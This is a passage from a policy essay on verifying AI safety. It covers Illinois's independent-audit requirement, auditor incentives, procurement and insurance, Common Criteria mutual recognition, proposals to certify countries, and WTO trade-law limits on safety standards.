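Campaigners criticised California's law for relying on the companies' own word. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois added a requirement that outsiders verify what companies disclose, which the law firm Cooley (2026) sees as a possible next phase of AI regulation.

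From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises without taking copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

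The auditor checks whether the company has the required framework and follows it. It does not have to test a model or judge the framework's quality, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every year. A representative of the technology lobby TechNet raised a different objection, telling legislators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, the Daily Herald reported. The bill's sponsor answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

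TechNet is right that the law requires audits before anyone has agreed what a good one is, but the audits could also create demand for a shared standard. Auditors want to be able to defend the reports they sign, which is far easier if they can point to a published method rather than personal judgement. Financial auditors rely on accounting rules in the same way. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is about a year and a half from the law's passage to build up auditing expertise.

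The incentive is weakest where the auditor wants to be hired again. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so it can replace a strict one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. They worry that without such measures auditing will become a box-ticking exercise.

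### Buyers and insurers

Large buyers can demand a test without a new AI law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest rules for health and defence. A developer that wants the contract has to comply, and it will often use the same process for its other customers because running separate ones costs more.

Government purchasing rules can spread a standard whether or not it is sound. In the Dual EC affair, US federal purchasing rules helped to put a suspect random number generator into dozens of products. Defence purchasing requirements are also hard for outsiders to influence, and foreign governments cannot copy those they have not seen. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, as the EU's does, and that the rules for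 those fields are often unpublished.

Insurers have a direct interest in good tests because they pay for accidents. In the 1890s American fire insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods. An insurer could charge an AI developer less if it passed a recognised test. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks, and they want government suppliers to carry explicit cover for those risks.

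Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average yearly loss is $100 million. If the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's average yearly cost is only $1 million. Safeguards that halve the risk would reduce the average yearly loss by $50 million but the insurer's cost by only $500,000, so a lower premium would give the developer little reason to pay for them. Insurers also have no claims history for estimating the chance of such a disaster. They are more likely to promote tests for common failures, such as leaked customer data, than tests for whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

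### Accepting another country's results

A developer that sells worldwide would benefit most if one test satisfied several governments. The Common Criteria, a set of rules for evaluating the security of computer products, are the closest working example. The United States, Canada and four European countries merged their separate rules in the 1990s, and ISO and IEC adopted the result as standard 15408 in 1999. More than 30 countries now belong to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, which works as follows:

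1. Experts write a *protection profile*, which lists what a type of product, such as a firewall, must withstand.
2. The maker states which requirements its own product meets.
3. A laboratory licensed by one member country examines the design and tests the product.
4. That country's certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate.
5. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

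Members periodically send experts to watch one another's evaluations. A maker shows its confidential design to one laboratory, and other governments see only a certificate and a public report. Frontier developers would also want to keep their confidential designs from foreign governments.

Government purchasing created much of the demand for evaluated products. From July 2002, American policy required systems that handle national security information to use them. Recognition of foreign certificates was valuable because a certificate from Germany or Japan could give a vendor access to American buyers.

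The scheme also shows the limits of trust between governments. Evaluations come in seven levels of thoroughness, and members originally accepted certificates up to the fourth. In 2014 they lowered the limit to the second, except where the evaluation followed a profile that members had written together. American officials in particular doubted that laboratories in different countries reached comparable results when evaluations relied on expert judgement. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept one another's certificates at higher levels.

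Three other limits would matter for AI:

- **A certificate covers one version.** Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at the fourth level in 2002, yet the company went on repairing serious flaws in it for years. AI developers change their products far more often.
- **The Common Criteria do not judge the strength of a cipher.** Each country decides that for itself. Governments would probably also keep their own tests for weapons knowledge and hacking.
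- **China is not a member.** It planned compulsory certification of its own for 13 types of security product, and foreign suppliers feared having to reveal source code. In 2009 it narrowed the requirement to government purchases, much as it had done with WAPI four years earlier.

For AI, the experience suggests that governments should begin by recognising each other's results on tests that require little judgement, such as automated tests with jointly written tasks, and recognise more as their testers' results converge. South Korea and Singapore got 8 and 39 per cent for the same model on their strictest measure, so a treaty obliging each to accept the other's verdict would be premature. Signed agreements are a poor guide to progress. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on cross-border enforcement partly by whether they have signed a cooperation arrangement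 or held joint investigations since 2024, but two governments could do both and still refuse each other's test results.

### Certifying countries

A more forceful proposal would make access to markets depend on a country's rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. It would check whether a state had adopted minimum rules for AI and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states advanced chips.

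Aviation offers a model for enforcing a shared AI standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but leaves punishment to national regulators. If the American regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, similarly publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

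The plan has several advantages for governments. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not learn developers' secrets. A small state without expert staff could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. If certification required a state to restrict trade with uncertified states, enforcement would be automatic, and a government that wanted to overlook another state's lack of certification would have to break the agreement openly.

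Chips are the easiest part of the system to control, because many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a shared list of controlled chips that each government would enforce itself, as they do under existing agreements on military technology.

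AI models are much harder to stop at a border. Anyone can download an open model, and a customs officer cannot tell which model helped design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control. They also warn that if one key market left, others could follow. If China remained outside, the certified states would have to refuse most Chinese factory goods or, more likely, ignore the rule.

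Great powers also agree less about AI than about aircraft or the spread of nuclear weapons, and Trager and colleagues name this as the main difficulty in governing such a body. Using chips as the reward would make the disagreement worse. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep safety talks separate from export controls and any global forum "rigidly non-regulatory". If China could lose its chips over a poor test result, Chinese testers would have good reason to withhold their results, and Beijing could easily see the test as another export control.

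American policy in 2026 gave other countries reason to worry about who controls access to AI models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model altogether. Washington later lifted the restriction on that model. Customers abroad had lost access because of a US decision, regardless of their own countries' safety rules. A certification system could improve on this by publishing the conditions for foreign access, provided that Washington agreed to be bound by it.

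### When a safety condition becomes a trade barrier

The WAPI rule addressed a real security weakness, but it was also a trade barrier because it made foreign firms depend on Chinese competitors and a secret cipher. An AI safety requirement would be a similar trade barrier if foreign developers had to show their models to a domestic rival or pass a secret test that domestic developers had helped write.

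The American state laws do well in this comparison. They apply the same duties to domestic and foreign companies and let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish. Their revenue threshold even favours foreign challengers, since a Chinese laboratory with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the heaviest duties.

Certifying countries raises a harder problem, because a ban based on origin would exclude safe models from uncertified countries along with dangerous ones. The WTO ruled on a similar scheme after the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, had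 negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the rest only four months. It then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered talks to everyone. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

An AI certification scheme could meet the same conditions by accepting different rules that achieve the same result, giving every country equal notice and a real chance to negotiate, and admitting products from uncertified countries if they pass a separate safety test. China's 2003 decree would have failed most of these conditions.

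Trager and colleagues argue that the trade restrictions they propose would probably be lawful. WTO judges weigh the importance of a measure's aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is available. Protecting lives is clearly important enough. The contribution is more doubtful, because a ban based on a test improves safety only if the test can tell dangerous models from safe ones. A country would have a good case against the ban if its model failed in one laboratory and passed in another. If only a group of allies had written the test, the country could also deny that the test was an international standard.

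The threat of a World Trade Organization (WTO) case is weaker now than when Washington used it over WAPI. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a losing government can often stall a case by appealing. Governments that want a safety rule to look fair will have to persuade trading partners directly.

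### Too low, too late or too friendly to incumbents

A standard that many governments accept may demand little. For example, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amended version, which brought the law closer to California's, cut both limits by 90 percent. A common standard can still leave room for stricter rules. Illinois copied the same template and added the audits that the other two states had left out, and aviation combines a worldwide minimum with stricter national rules. A weak standard does the most damage when it stops governments from demanding more, so an agreement should let them do so. Illinois's rule that a federal substitute must be at least as strict as the state's own law is a useful model.

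The risk of delay is a harder objection to answer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, because the harmonised standards were not ready. A rule that waits for a committee can leave the public unprotected. The EU handled general-purpose models better, because the duties began on time and the code of practice filled in for the missing standards. The state laws also let the details change, since developers must review their frameworks every year. But the laws fix the training threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and as methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer.

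The third suspicion is that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Capitol Wolf reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. Belfield replies that a high computing threshold confines the burden to a handful of companies, which would spend little on compliance compared with training a model. The states' revenue threshold also protects small firms. These thresholds answer the cost concern well, but the revenue threshold creates a safety gap, because a well-funded start-up with few sales could build a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and owe only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

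It also does not deal with influence over the test. Large developers have the most experience with evaluations, so any committee will want their engineers, who may favour tasks and scoring rules that suit their own models. Excluding them would produce a worse test. A committee can limit the bias by publishing who proposed each part and by giving smaller developers, open-model makers and foreign institutes a vote. It can also choose an editor who has no model on the market. SC 27 did the opposite when it let the NSA's engineers edit the standard for their own ciphers.
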